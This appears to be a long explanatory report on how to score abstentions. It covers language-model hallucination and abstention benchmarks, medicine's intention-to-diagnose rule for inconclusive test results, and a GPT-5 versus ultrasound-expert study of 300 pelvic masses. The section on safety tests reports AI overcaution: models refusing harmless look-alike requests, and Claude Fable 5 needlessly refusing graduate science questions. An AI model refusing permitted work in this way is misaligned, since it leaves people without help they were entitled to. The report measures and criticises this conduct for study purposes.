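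*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations for hallucination. One is that training on human ratings rewards answers that people like to hear. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, argues that false answers are avoidable because a model can always abstain. The proof and the post conflict less than they seem to, because they define hallucination differently. The proof's definition covers any mismatch with the true answer, which seems to include "I don't know", while OpenAI counts only confident falsehoods.

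Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do. They acknowledge that users seldom say how sure they want a model to be, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

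### Do models follow a stated rule?

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) follow such a rule. The prompt asked them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given threshold, and promised matching credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

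Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by 0.8 points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and up to 40% for one model, the decisions were inconsistent across thresholds. For instance, a model might decline a question at a lenient threshold but answer it at a strict one. At the 75% threshold, all 12 models scored worse than if they had declined every question.

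Poor self-knowledge can't be the only reason. In a separate test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04.

These were small models. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they too would have scored higher by never answering. The effect of wording is more worrying for comparisons with people. Abstention was 24% when Moon phrased the same 75% rule as a points penalty, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt allowed "I don't know" without setting a threshold. A comparison between people and AI systems could therefore have a different winner depending on which wording the researchers used.

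Even counting the abstentions took judgment. Under the plain version of the rule, more than a third of the replies that Moon's grading model classed as abstentions did not state the abstention in their first sentence.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. The model answers every question, then rates whether each answer is true, and a separate program converts the rating into a probability and releases only answers above the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced coverage as intended, from 46% of questions to 4%. But the conversion has to be fitted on questions with known answers. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than never answering.

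### Questions that nobody should answer

Abstaining is the correct response to some questions, whatever the scoring rule. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, nobody can say how much to give without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 sets of questions that include such cases, along with questions involving false premises, outdated facts and matters of opinion. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

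A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, and found that it was generally high. For several math and science sets, they paired ordinary exam questions with copies that had the essential information deleted. To do well on both versions, a model has to answer the original and decline the copy, so a model that always answers or always abstains will do badly on one of them.

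The 20 models tested, from 2024 and 2025, are now out of date, but the results are still relevant to the argument about incentives. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. In one family of open models, a training stage that rewards only verifiably right answers also reduced abstention. This is better evidence for Kalai and colleagues' view than a review of leaderboards, because the models' behavior changed after training with the kind of reward Kalai and colleagues blame. On questions that had become unanswerable because the facts had changed since the models' training, the more accurate models tended to be worse at abstaining.

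Small score differences on this benchmark mean little because the model that graded the replies matched human labels only 88% of the time. It also had to use a broad definition of abstention that includes partial answers and answers with caveats.

### When refusing is the safe answer

Many safety tests work like TruthfulQA's first measure. Researchers send a model harmful requests and count each refusal as a pass. A model that refuses everything therefore gets the best possible score, and if the test contains only harmful requests, the scores can't distinguish that model from one that refuses with good judgment. Researchers can address this by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and counting how many the model refuses. The figures below are invented.

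| | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| Model B | 99 | 60 | 39 |
| Model C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| People | 90 | 5 | 85 |

On the harmful requests alone, Model C scores as the safest and the people as the least safe. The harmless requests show that C doesn't distinguish between the two kinds at all, while the people distinguish between them as well as Model A does.

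The difference in the last column weights both mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally bad. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 doubtful-looking requests are really harmful. Switching from Model A to Model B would stop 4 more harmful requests and turn away 4,950 more harmless ones. That might be a good trade for requests about biological weapons but a terrible one for requests about medication doses. The harmless requests in such a test are deliberately confusing, so refusal rates on them overstate how often a model turns people away in everyday use.

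Models also needlessly refuse questions that weren't written to trick them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a standard set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% when another model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. A safety test that contained only harmful requests would not reveal these needless refusals.

Tests of bias would have the same weakness if they asked only questions that can't be answered. One well-known set, for example, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would get every question of this kind right. To guard against this, the set also asks each question with enough detail to make "I don't know" wrong, but a score on the unanswerable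 versions alone would still overrate such a model.

Human comparison groups are rare in safety testing, probably for practical and ethical reasons. To match a model's task exactly, researchers would have to ask people to write instructions for crimes. People's refusals also depend on who is asking. A pharmacist might tell a nurse something they would not tell a stranger, and could ask what the information was for. Developers also usually want to know whether a model follows company policy, and testing untrained people can't help answer that.

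### What a fair human comparison would need

A fair truthfulness test would give people and the model the same questions, the same access to the internet and the same instruction about when to decline. For TruthfulQA, that means either giving people the "no comment unless completely certain" instruction or withholding it from the model. The test would also need many more than one human participant. Collecting best guesses afterwards on the declined questions would show whether a low score reflected caution or ignorance.

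Safety tests would need a different design, because nobody should have to produce a harmful answer to take part. Researchers could show a mix of harmful and harmless requests to people who handle similar ones at work, such as pharmacists or reference librarians, and ask only whether they would help. The model would make the same yes-or-no decision, and researchers would need to check separately that it behaves the way it says it would. The people and the model should also be able to ask for more information, and researchers should count those replies separately from refusals.

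Someone also has to decide which requests are harmful. If responses are scored against the developer's policy, which the model was trained on, people who have never seen that policy would lose points for reasonable disagreements. Either the people should read the policy first, or an independent panel should label the requests and exclude those its members disagree on.

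## How diagnostic medicine counts inconclusive test results

Medical researchers had to score missing answers long before AI researchers did. A scan can be too blurred to read, and a blood test can land between normal and abnormal. Such an inconclusive result, neither positive nor negative, is in effect an unanswered question. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, guidance for researchers writing up diagnostic studies, mentions rates of inconclusive results of up to 40%.

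Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. They sort the patients into a 2×2 table, with positive and negative results in the rows and people with and without the disease in the columns. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Researchers need both figures because a test that came back positive for everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero, like a model that refuses harmful and harmless requests alike.

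An inconclusive result fits none of the four cells of a 2×2 table, so researchers who use the table have to leave the patient out or count the result as positive or negative.

### Kinds of inconclusive result

In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) proposed adding a third row to the table and distinguished three kinds of result that might go in it. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet minimum standards, such as one run on a contaminated urine sample. An intermediate result is more suggestive of disease than a negative result but less suggestive than a positive one. An indeterminate result does not change the probability of disease.

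The last two definitions rest on the likelihood ratio, which is how common a result is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it. An indeterminate result has a ratio of about 1. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) treats indeterminate results as a special case of intermediate ones, because 1 normally lies between the ratios for a negative and a positive result.

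Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that researchers often use these terms interchangeably, and proposed a simpler distinction between invalid and valid inconclusive results. A result is invalid if the test did not work or nobody recorded the outcome, and valid if the test worked but the answer was unclear. Repeating the test may fix an invalid result but should give much the same answer for a valid one. They would put only valid results in the third row and list the invalid ones separately, with their causes.

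Invalid results can still carry information. Ultrasound images of a heart valve may be unreadable because the valve is heavily calcified, and calcification is a sign of disease. Leaving patients with invalid results out of the analysis avoids bias only if the failures are unrelated to the condition being tested for.

Researchers create some valid inconclusive results by setting separate cutoffs for negative and positive results. One study of a blood test for heart failure treated levels below 167 nanograms per liter as negative, levels above 462 as positive and everything between as inconclusive. These cutoffs work like a confidence threshold. Moving them further apart makes the remaining results more accurate but leaves more patients without an answer, so a developer can raise a test's published accuracy without improving the test itself.

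### One set of scans, five pairs of scores

Shinkins and colleagues illustrate the choices with a study of CT urography (a scan of the urinary tract) as a test for bladder cancer. Researchers call the extended table a 3×2 table because it has three rows and two columns.

| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

The 111 inconclusive scans are 15% of the total. The next table shows how handling them differently changes the two accuracy figures. Shinkins and colleagues calculated the first two rows, and the others follow from the same counts.

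| Inconclusive scans are | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 94% | 100% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% |
| Counted as negative | 88% | 100% |
| Counted as errors | 88% | 83% |
| Counted as correct | 95% | 100% |

Excluding the inconclusive results makes the scan look nearly perfect. It also hides that most of these results came from people without cancer, who would have needed a further procedure to find that out.

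The inconclusive scans were still informative. About 20% of all the patients had bladder cancer, compared with 9% of those with an inconclusive scan (10 of 111) and under 2% of those with a negative one. An inconclusive scan had a likelihood ratio of 0.40, so it was an intermediate result, and a doctor who ignored it would have overestimated the patient's risk.

Medical researchers use different names for some of the measures used with AI systems. They call coverage "test yield", the share of results that are positive or negative, and here it is 85%. They call overall accuracy "effectiveness", the share of all results that are correct, and here it is 84%. Shinkins and colleagues are wary of relying on these figures to warn readers that inconclusive results were excluded, because readers may skip an unfamiliar number and remember only the sensitivity and specificity. Later meta-analyses also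 usually use only those two figures.

### The intention-to-diagnose rule

The fourth row of the table, in which every inconclusive scan counts as an error, follows a rule called intention to diagnose. The name echoes "intention to treat", the principle in drug trials that patients stay in the analysis even if they never finish the treatment. The rule works as follows:

1. Include everyone who was supposed to have the test, whether or not it produced a usable result.
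2. Use the reference standard to find out who has the disease.
3. Enter the results in a 3×2 table.
4. Count an inconclusive result in a person with the disease as a false negative.
5. Count an inconclusive result in a person without the disease as a false positive.
6. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from all the patients in each column.

If the reference standard can also be inconclusive, the table needs a third column, making it 3×3. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend both the larger table and the rule, which they see as protection against overestimating accuracy. In AI testing, the extra column would hold questions with no agreed answer, such as the Japanese radiology questions on which the specialists writing the answer key disagreed. Those questions would then be counted instead of dropped from the test.

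The rule calculates overall accuracy separately for the sick and the healthy. It multiplies sensitivity among the readable results by the share of sick people whose results were readable, and specificity among the readable results by the share of healthy people whose results were readable. For the bladder scans, 130/138 × 138/148 gives 88%.

Researchers can still miscount inconclusive results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous transthoracic needle biopsy among peripheral pulmonary lesions*, Basiri, Sharifnezhad and colleagues (2024) compared needle biopsies of the lung with the results of surgery in 94 patients, and reported a sensitivity of 75.4% and a specificity of 91.4%. Their percentages imply that two biopsies with too little tissue to evaluate were each counted twice, as missed cancers in the sensitivity and as false alarms in the specificity. Each patient either had cancer or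 did not, so each biopsy should have lowered only one of the two figures. With only two such biopsies the error is small (the correct specificity could be as high as 97%), but with 20 it would be substantial.

### Unreadable heart scans

The best-known application of the rule concerns coronary CT angiography, which uses a CT scanner to look for narrowed arteries in the heart. The reference standard is conventional angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries. Calcium deposits can make segments of an artery impossible to judge on the CT images. According to Pavlou and colleagues, researchers can then count an unreadable segment as diseased, count it as healthy, or exclude either the segment or the whole patient.

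Schütz's (2013) Berlin medical thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, examined how much this matters. It was based on a 2012 paper with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. The search found 120 eligible studies with 10,287 patients in total, which handled unreadable scans in very different ways. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to build both a 2×2 and a 3×2 table.

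In those 26 studies, pooled sensitivity was 98.2% when unreadable scans were excluded and 92.7% when they were counted as errors. Counting them raised the number of people with narrowed arteries whom the scan missed from about 2 in 100 to about 7. It also lowered the likelihood ratio of a positive result from 9.1 to 4.4, which implies that specificity fell by roughly ten points, from about 89% to 79%.

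In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (2014), Ma, Suri and Chu reanalyzed the same 26 studies with slightly different statistics.

| Unreadable scans are | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |
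| Modeled as missing | 98.0% | 87.5% |

Because the rule multiplies each figure by the share of scans that were readable, the unreadable share can also be estimated from the table. It was about 6% among people with narrowed arteries and 13% among people without. This difference, which a single overall rate would have hidden, explains why specificity fell more than sensitivity.

The 26 studies may not be typical of the 120, because they are the ones that reported unreadable scans in full. The size of the drop also depends on the equipment. Later meta-analyses of heart CT adopted the rule, including *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* and *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*. In the second, most unreadable results came from 14 studies that used older scanners with fewer than 64 rows of detectors.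 A score that counts unreadable scans as errors therefore goes out of date as scanners improve, probably faster than one that leaves them out.

### Is the rule too harsh?

A doctor who gets an unclear result usually orders another test. In the bladder cancer study, patients with an inconclusive scan would have gone on to cystoscopy, in which a surgeon looks into the bladder with a camera. The scan gave 8 people with cancer a false all-clear. Under intention to diagnose, the 10 people with cancer whose scans were inconclusive also count as missed, which brings the total to 18, even though those 10 would have had further testing.

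Intention to diagnose counts an unclear result as negative in sick people and positive in healthy ones. A doctor couldn't do this, because doctors don't know who is sick and have to follow one policy for everybody. Treating unclear scans as positive gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83%, while treating them as negative gives 88% and 100%. Intention to diagnose takes the worse figure from each, 88% and 83%, which no policy could produce. It is best understood as a lower bound on both figures.

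Shinkins and colleagues recommend basing the analysis on what doctors will do with the result. If the scan is meant to replace an initial camera examination, unclear scans should count as positive, because those patients will need the more invasive procedure too. This seems right, but it requires knowing the clinical plan, and the choice can change the results a great deal. In one study of MRI scans for torn knee cartilage, specificity was 94% or 47% depending on which grades on a five-point scale counted as a tear.

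A good argument for the rule, however, is that it does not reward a test for giving clear results only in easy cases. Unclear results also harm patients through delay, cost and the risks of the next procedure. For example, a patient whose heart scan is unreadable may need the catheter procedure that the scan was meant to avoid.

Ma and colleagues object to intention to diagnose on statistical grounds. They simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%, and made 10% of the results unreadable at random. Excluding those results gave estimates almost exactly equal to the true values. Intention to diagnose gave estimates of about 61% for sensitivity and 79% for specificity, and virtually none of its confidence intervals for specificity contained the true value.

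Their preferred alternative treats unreadable results as missing data. The model estimates sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients who have the disease in each study, and allows all three to vary together across studies. Patients with unreadable scans count only toward the estimate of how common the disease is. That estimate affects the predictive values, which are the probabilities that a positive or negative result is right. For the heart scans, the model estimated that 47.8% of patients had narrowed arteries, compared with 49.3% when unreadable scans were excluded. The sensitivity and specificity estimates were almost identical under the two methods.

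The simulation can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that among patients with the same disease status, whether a result is readable is unrelated to what it would have shown. Excluding unreadable results is bound to do well under that assumption. The assumption is doubtful for heart scans, since a radiologist forced to judge a heavily calcified artery would probably make more mistakes than usual. The two sides are also measuring different things. Ma and colleagues estimate how accurate the test is when it gives a readable result, while intention to diagnose measures how often a patient who has the test gets a correct answer from it.

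Stahlmann and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles on missing and inconclusive results and found many other methods for handling them. The simpler methods replace each missing or inconclusive result with a single value, as intention to diagnose does. More complex methods include multiple imputation and latent class models, which combine several imperfect tests when no reference standard is reliable. Most of the methods for missing test results assume the results are missing at random, and only a few can handle results missing not at random.

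Researchers rarely use the more elaborate methods. Stahlmann and colleagues suggest that the methods are hard to find and apply, and only seven of the articles came with code. They don't recommend one method over the others, because nobody has compared them systematically. They advise repeating the analysis under different assumptions, especially when many results are missing.

### When software reads the image

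Software that interprets medical images also produces inconclusive results. In *Difficulties with defining diagnostic accuracy study outcomes* (2015), Banister, Ramsay and colleagues compared four imaging techniques for glaucoma, an eye disease, in 943 people. Between 4% and 8% of the outputs were indeterminate, depending on the technique. Some images were of poor quality, some patients could not manage the test, and in some cases the machine produced no classification.

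Unreadable images matter more when no doctor looks at them. IDx-DR is an autonomous AI system that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Its pivotal trial, published in 2018, enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics. The system could grade the images of 96.1% of participants. Among those participants, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%.

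If ungradable images were equally common in people with and without the disease, intention to diagnose would lower sensitivity to 83.8%, which is below the target, and specificity to 87.2%. To keep sensitivity above 85%, the system would have needed gradable images from at least 97.5% of the people with the disease. If the clinic instead refers everyone with ungradable images to an eye doctor, those results count as positives. Sensitivity is then 87.7% and specificity 87.2%, both above their targets. Referral is the sensible course for the patient, so the second calculation is closer to how the system would perform in practice, provided that people keep their appointments.

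An imaging system can also be designed to pass difficult scans to a radiologist. Suppose that, out of 1,000 scans, the system reads 800 and gets 97% of them right. A radiologist reads the other 200, which are harder, and gets 85% right. Together they get 946 right. If the same radiologist would have got 930 right reading all 1,000 alone, the arrangement adds 16 correct readings.

Neither of the usual scores shows this. Leaving out the 200 scans the system didn't read makes it look four points better than the radiologist (97% to 93%), but the radiologist would have got 95% right on the 800 scans the system read. Counting the 200 as errors lowers the system's score to 77.6% and makes it look far worse than the radiologist. The useful comparison is between the radiologist alone and the two together.

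### What carries over to language models

The distinction between valid and invalid results applies well to AI systems. A dropped connection or garbled reply is like a contaminated sample, and researchers can ask the question again. "I'm not sure" is like a blood level between the two cutoffs, and belongs in the results. Safety refusals don't fit neatly into either category. Asking again will often produce another refusal, just as repeating a valid test often gives the same result, but the refusal tells researchers little about what the model would have answered.

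The 3×2 table suits any task with a yes-or-no answer, and researchers have already applied intention to diagnose to GPT-5 in a comparison with ultrasound experts on 300 pelvic masses. Reporting abstentions separately for cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no is useful on such tasks, because the two rates can differ greatly, as they did for the heart scans. Most questions put to language models have many possible wrong answers and no counterpart to sick and healthy patients. For these questions, the table has a single column of right, wrong and unanswered, and intention to diagnose becomes ordinary overall accuracy.

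AI benchmarks have no equivalent of the follow-up test. When a bladder scan is unclear, doctors know which procedure comes next, roughly how accurate it is and how much it burdens the patient. A person whose question a chatbot declines might ask an expert, try another chatbot or give up, and the benchmark has no data on which. Researchers who want to give a model credit for declining a question would have to specify who or what receives it next and measure how well that person or system answers it.

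Researchers can often get a best guess from a language model after it abstains, but they can't get a reading from a blurred scan. With language models, they can therefore check what Ma and colleagues had to assume.

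## GPT-5 and ultrasound experts classifying 300 pelvic masses

A growth on or near an ovary may be a harmless cyst or a cancer, and doctors need to judge which before they operate. A general gynecologist can remove or monitor a benign mass, but patients with ovarian cancer do better when a cancer surgeon treats them. Doctors usually can't take a sample before surgery, because puncturing the growth could spread cancer cells, so they rely heavily on the ultrasound scan.

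*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of classifying the same 300 masses, from patients at two hospitals in Bari, Italy. Pathologists examined the tissue after surgery and found that 155 were malignant and 145 benign.

The human baseline was the judgment of two examiners, one at each hospital, each with at least 15 years' experience. A second method, the Simple Rules, is a checklist from the International Ovarian Tumor Analysis group with five features that suggest cancer, such as very strong blood flow, and five that suggest a benign mass, such as having only one chamber. A mass with features from only one list is classified accordingly, but the result is inconclusive if it has features from both lists or neither.

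ADNEX, a statistical model from the same group, estimates the probability of cancer from up to nine facts, including the patient's age and the size of the mass. Soccio and colleagues classified a mass as malignant if this probability was above 10%, so ADNEX always gave an answer. The last two methods were GPT-5 with two prompts, A and B.

### What GPT-5 had to work with

GPT-5 received an expert's description of each mass in standard terms, but no images. The researchers entered each description into a new ChatGPT conversation, with web browsing and memory turned off. Prompt A gave the type of mass (for example, a single-chambered cyst with a solid part), its size and a blood-flow score from 1 to 4. Prompt B added the patient's level of CA125, a protein that is often raised in ovarian cancer.

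The prompt prescribed a format for the answer. Two of the researchers read the replies and coded a reply as inconclusive if it did not explicitly call the mass benign or malignant. Under this rule, a reply counts as inconclusive whether the model was unsure or declined to give a medical opinion. In the paper's sample question, the researchers asked only which diagnosis was more likely, so GPT-5 could have answered with a guess.

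GPT-5 gave no verdict on 27 masses with prompt A and 13 with prompt B. In a separate task, Soccio and colleagues asked it to name the exact type of growth. This is much harder than choosing between two categories, yet GPT-5 left only 11 masses unanswered. That prompt included more detail than A or B, but the low number suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the missing answers.

| Method | Cancers identified (of 155) | Benign masses identified (of 145) | Wrong | Inconclusive |
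|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 145 | 117 | 38 | 0 |
| Simple Rules | 83 | 117 | 26 | 74 (51 malignant, 23 benign) |
| ADNEX | 152 | 72 | 76 | 0 |
| GPT-5, prompt A | 112 | 108 | 53 | 27 (14 malignant, 13 benign) |
| GPT-5, prompt B | 114 | 110 | 63 | 13 (6 malignant, 7 benign) |

### Accuracy under four rules

Soccio and colleagues used the intention-to-diagnose rule for their main results, so every inconclusive case counted as an error. Because they also published the counts above, readers can calculate accuracy under other rules. The last column gives the worst-case bounds, which range from counting every inconclusive case as wrong to counting every one as right.

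| Method | Counted as errors | Dropped | Counted as malignant | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Simple Rules | 66.7% | 88.5% | 83.7% | 66.7% to 91.3% |
| ADNEX | 74.7% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5, prompt A | 73.3% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 73.3% to 82.3% |
| GPT-5, prompt B | 74.7% | 78.0% | 76.7% | 74.7% to 79.0% |

The Simple Rules come last, 21 points behind the experts, if inconclusive cases count as errors, but first by about a point if those cases are dropped.

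The ranking of the two prompts also depends on how missing verdicts are scored. With Prompt B, which included the CA125 level, GPT-5 classified 14 more masses, 4 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Prompt B is therefore better only if a missing verdict gets less than 29% of the credit for a correct one (4/14). The difference of four correct verdicts is small enough that a second run might reverse it.

Counting inconclusive cases as malignant matches a policy that a hospital could adopt. *Predicting the risk of malignancy in adnexal masses* (Timmerman, Van Calster and colleagues, 2016) gives it as an alternative to asking an expert, because cancer is common among the masses that the Simple Rules can't classify. The policy would have worked fairly well in Bari, where 51 of the 74 inconclusive masses were malignant. The Simple Rules would then have produced 28 false alarms, the same number as the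 experts, and identified 134 cancers, compared with the experts' 145.

In other places the policy can catch more cancers than experts do, but with more false alarms. *Validation of the Performance of International Ovarian Tumor Analysis (IOTA) Methods* (2017) found that it caught 94% of early-stage cancers, compared with 90% for experts, but correctly cleared only 73% of benign masses, compared with 87%. The policy's results also depend on the hospital. In the 2016 data on 4,848 patients, 49% of the inconclusive masses at cancer centers were malignant, compared with 23% at other hospitals. Treating all inconclusive masses as benign would be dangerous anywhere. In Bari it would have meant missing another 51 cancers, and the Simple Rules would again have come last, at 74.3%.

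The experts stay ahead of GPT-5 under every rule. In the case most favorable to GPT-5, where it is right about all 27 masses it left unclassified with prompt A, it gets 247 of the 300 right (82.3%) and the experts get 262. Some of that 15-mass lead could be chance. The experts must also have done better on the 273 masses that GPT-5 did classify. At most 27 of their 262 correct answers can be for masses it left out, so they got at least 235 of the 273 right (86%), compared with GPT-5's 220 (81%). The same reasoning gives them at least 87% on the masses GPT-5 classified with prompt B, where it scored 78%.

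GPT-5's ranking against ADNEX is less stable. With prompt A, GPT-5 is slightly behind ADNEX if inconclusive cases count as errors and ahead under the other rules. With prompt B, it ties with ADNEX at worst, with 224 correct each, but their mistakes are very different. ADNEX missed 3 cancers and raised 73 false alarms, while GPT-5 missed 35 and raised 28. Many doctors would prefer ADNEX's mistakes. Accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, however inconclusive cases are counted.

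Intention to diagnose also makes the published predictive values misleading. In the main analysis, the Simple Rules have a positive predictive value (the chance that a "malignant" result is right) of 74.8%. But the rules classified 88 masses as malignant, and 83 of them (94.3%) were. The lower figure also counts the 23 benign masses that the rules left unclassified, as if they had been classified as malignant. Soccio and colleagues report the higher figure in a secondary analysis, and it is the one that applies to a patient with a "malignant" result.

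### Experts against the Simple Rules

The Simple Rules' 88.5% accuracy is for the 226 masses they could classify, whereas the experts' 87.3% is for all 300. If the other 74 were harder to classify, the comparison favors the rules. A fair comparison would use the experts' accuracy on the same 226 masses, which Soccio and colleagues do not report.

The published counts leave a wide range for the experts' accuracy on the 226 masses with conclusive Simple Rules results. Across all 300 masses, the experts made 38 mistakes, 10 of them missed cancers and 28 false alarms. If all 38 were on the 226 masses, the experts got 83.2% of those right. But up to 33 could have been on the 74 inconclusive masses (all 10 missed cancers, plus a false alarm on each of the 23 benign ones), which would put the experts at 97.8% on the 226. They beat the Simple Rules on the 226 if at least 13 of their mistakes were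 on the inconclusive masses. An even spread would put about 9 there.

*Simple ultrasound rules to distinguish between benign and malignant adnexal masses* (2010), an older and larger study by Timmerman, Ameye and colleagues, includes the missing comparison. It tested the checklist on 1,938 women at 19 centers. The checklist classified 1,501 masses, 1,423 of them correctly, and the experts classified 1,419 of the same 1,501 correctly, so both were correct for about 95% of them.

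The experts in that study were wrong about 5.5% of the masses that the checklist could classify and 16.5% of those it could not, so the inconclusive masses were evidently harder for people too. If the error rates of the experts in Bari had the same three-to-one ratio, about 19 of their 38 mistakes were on the inconclusive masses. They would then have classified about 92% of the other 226 correctly, a few points more than the Simple Rules. This estimate is rough, since the ratio comes from other hospitals and examiners, but it is a better guide than either 66.7% or 88.5%.

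An earlier study from the same cancer institute in Bari, with three of the same authors, shows how much the scoring of unclassified cases can affect a published ranking. In *An explainable machine learning model to solid adnexal masses diagnosis*, Fanizzi, Arezzo and colleagues (2024) tested the Simple Rules on 110 solid masses and excluded the 12 that the rules could not classify. The rules scored 94.9% and ranked first, ahead of expert judgment at 93.6%. Fanizzi and colleagues point out the exclusion. If they had counted unclassified masses as errors, as Soccio and colleagues did two years later, the rules would have scored 84.5% (93 of 110), well below the experts.

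### Sending the unclear masses to an expert

When the Simple Rules checklist gives an inconclusive result, the 2010 study recommends referring the patient to an experienced examiner. The checklist and the examiner can then be treated as one system and given a single accuracy. On the 1,938 masses in that study, the combined system would have been right about 1,788 (92.3%), compared with 1,784 (92.1%) for experts who judged every mass themselves. The experts would have had to see only 437 patients, or 23%. The *ESGO/ISUOG/IOTA/ESGE Consensus Statement on preoperative diagnosis of ovarian tumours* (2021), guidance from four European and international medical groups, reports that a meta-analysis also found that the combination matched expert examiners.

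For Bari, the combined system would score 200 plus the number of the 74 inconclusive masses that the experts got right. The experts alone scored 262, so the combination would beat them if they got at least 63 of the 74 right (85%). Their score on those 74 is missing. It would also show whether the experts beat the Simple Rules on the 226 masses the rules could classify, because subtracting it from 262 gives the experts' score on those masses.

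At the three-to-one ratio from the 2010 study, the experts would have classified about 55 of the 74 masses correctly. The combined system would then score about 85%, slightly below the experts alone but far above the 66.7% that put the Simple Rules last. Based on the published counts alone, the combined score could be anywhere from 80.3% to 91.3%.

In a combined system, researchers can measure the value of an abstention instead of assuming it. That value is the chance that the next person gets the case right, which was 84% for the experts in the 2010 study.

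GPT-5 would gain much less from the same arrangement. It gave wrong verdicts on 53 masses with prompt A and 63 with prompt B, while the experts made only 38 mistakes in total. An expert who sees only the unclassified masses can't correct these errors, so even if the expert got every referred mass right, combined accuracy would be only 82.3% with prompt A and 79.0% with prompt B. To match the experts, GPT-5 would have to refer many more masses, mostly ones it would otherwise get wrong. One way to test whether it could do this would be to ask it for a probability instead of a verdict.

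The combination also has to save the expert some work. In Bari it would have saved little, because an expert had already scanned and described every mass before GPT-5 received it. The 2010 study has a similar weakness, because experienced examiners did all the scans and the researchers worked out the checklist results afterwards.

Less experienced examiners seem to leave more masses unclassified when they use the Simple Rules. In *Ultrasound Assessment of Adnexal Pathology* (2021), a small study of 50 masses, an expert using the rules left 4% unclassified, while two less experienced examiners left 18% and 20% and would therefore have referred about one patient in five.

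*Diagnostic Performance of Risk of Malignancy Algorithm (ROMA), Risk of Malignancy Index* (Ngu, Chai and colleagues, 2022) tested the arrangement in more realistic conditions at four Hong Kong hospitals. Gynecologists with only basic ultrasound training scanned 690 women and applied the Simple Rules. They referred the 171 women with inconclusive results to experts, who diagnosed roughly three-quarters of them correctly. The whole system was 89% accurate.

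That is a good result, but the first step was weaker than in the 2010 study. Among the masses they could classify, the Simple Rules identified 81% of the cancers, compared with 92% in 2010. Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap, but less skilled scanning probably contributed too. Under this system, a woman whose cancer the checklist classifies as benign is never referred to an expert. Ngu and colleagues also can't show whether the combination matched experts working alone, because their experts assessed only the referred women.

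Another solution is to get rid of the inconclusive category. In 2016, Timmerman and colleagues used the ten features of the Simple Rules to estimate the risk of cancer for every mass. Among masses with none of the ten features, which the original rules can't classify, 50% were malignant at cancer centers and 22% at other hospitals. A hospital can then choose its own risk cutoff for classifying a mass as malignant. A 30% cutoff correctly classified 89% of cancers and 85% of benign masses, while a 1% cutoff correctly classified 99.7% of cancers but only 34% of benign masses.

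### Limits of the Bari study

Soccio and colleagues ran each prompt only once per mass, which they acknowledge as a limitation. On a second run, GPT-5 might have classified some of the 27 masses it had left inconclusive, and it might have changed some of its other verdicts. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how many of the 27 would have stayed inconclusive.

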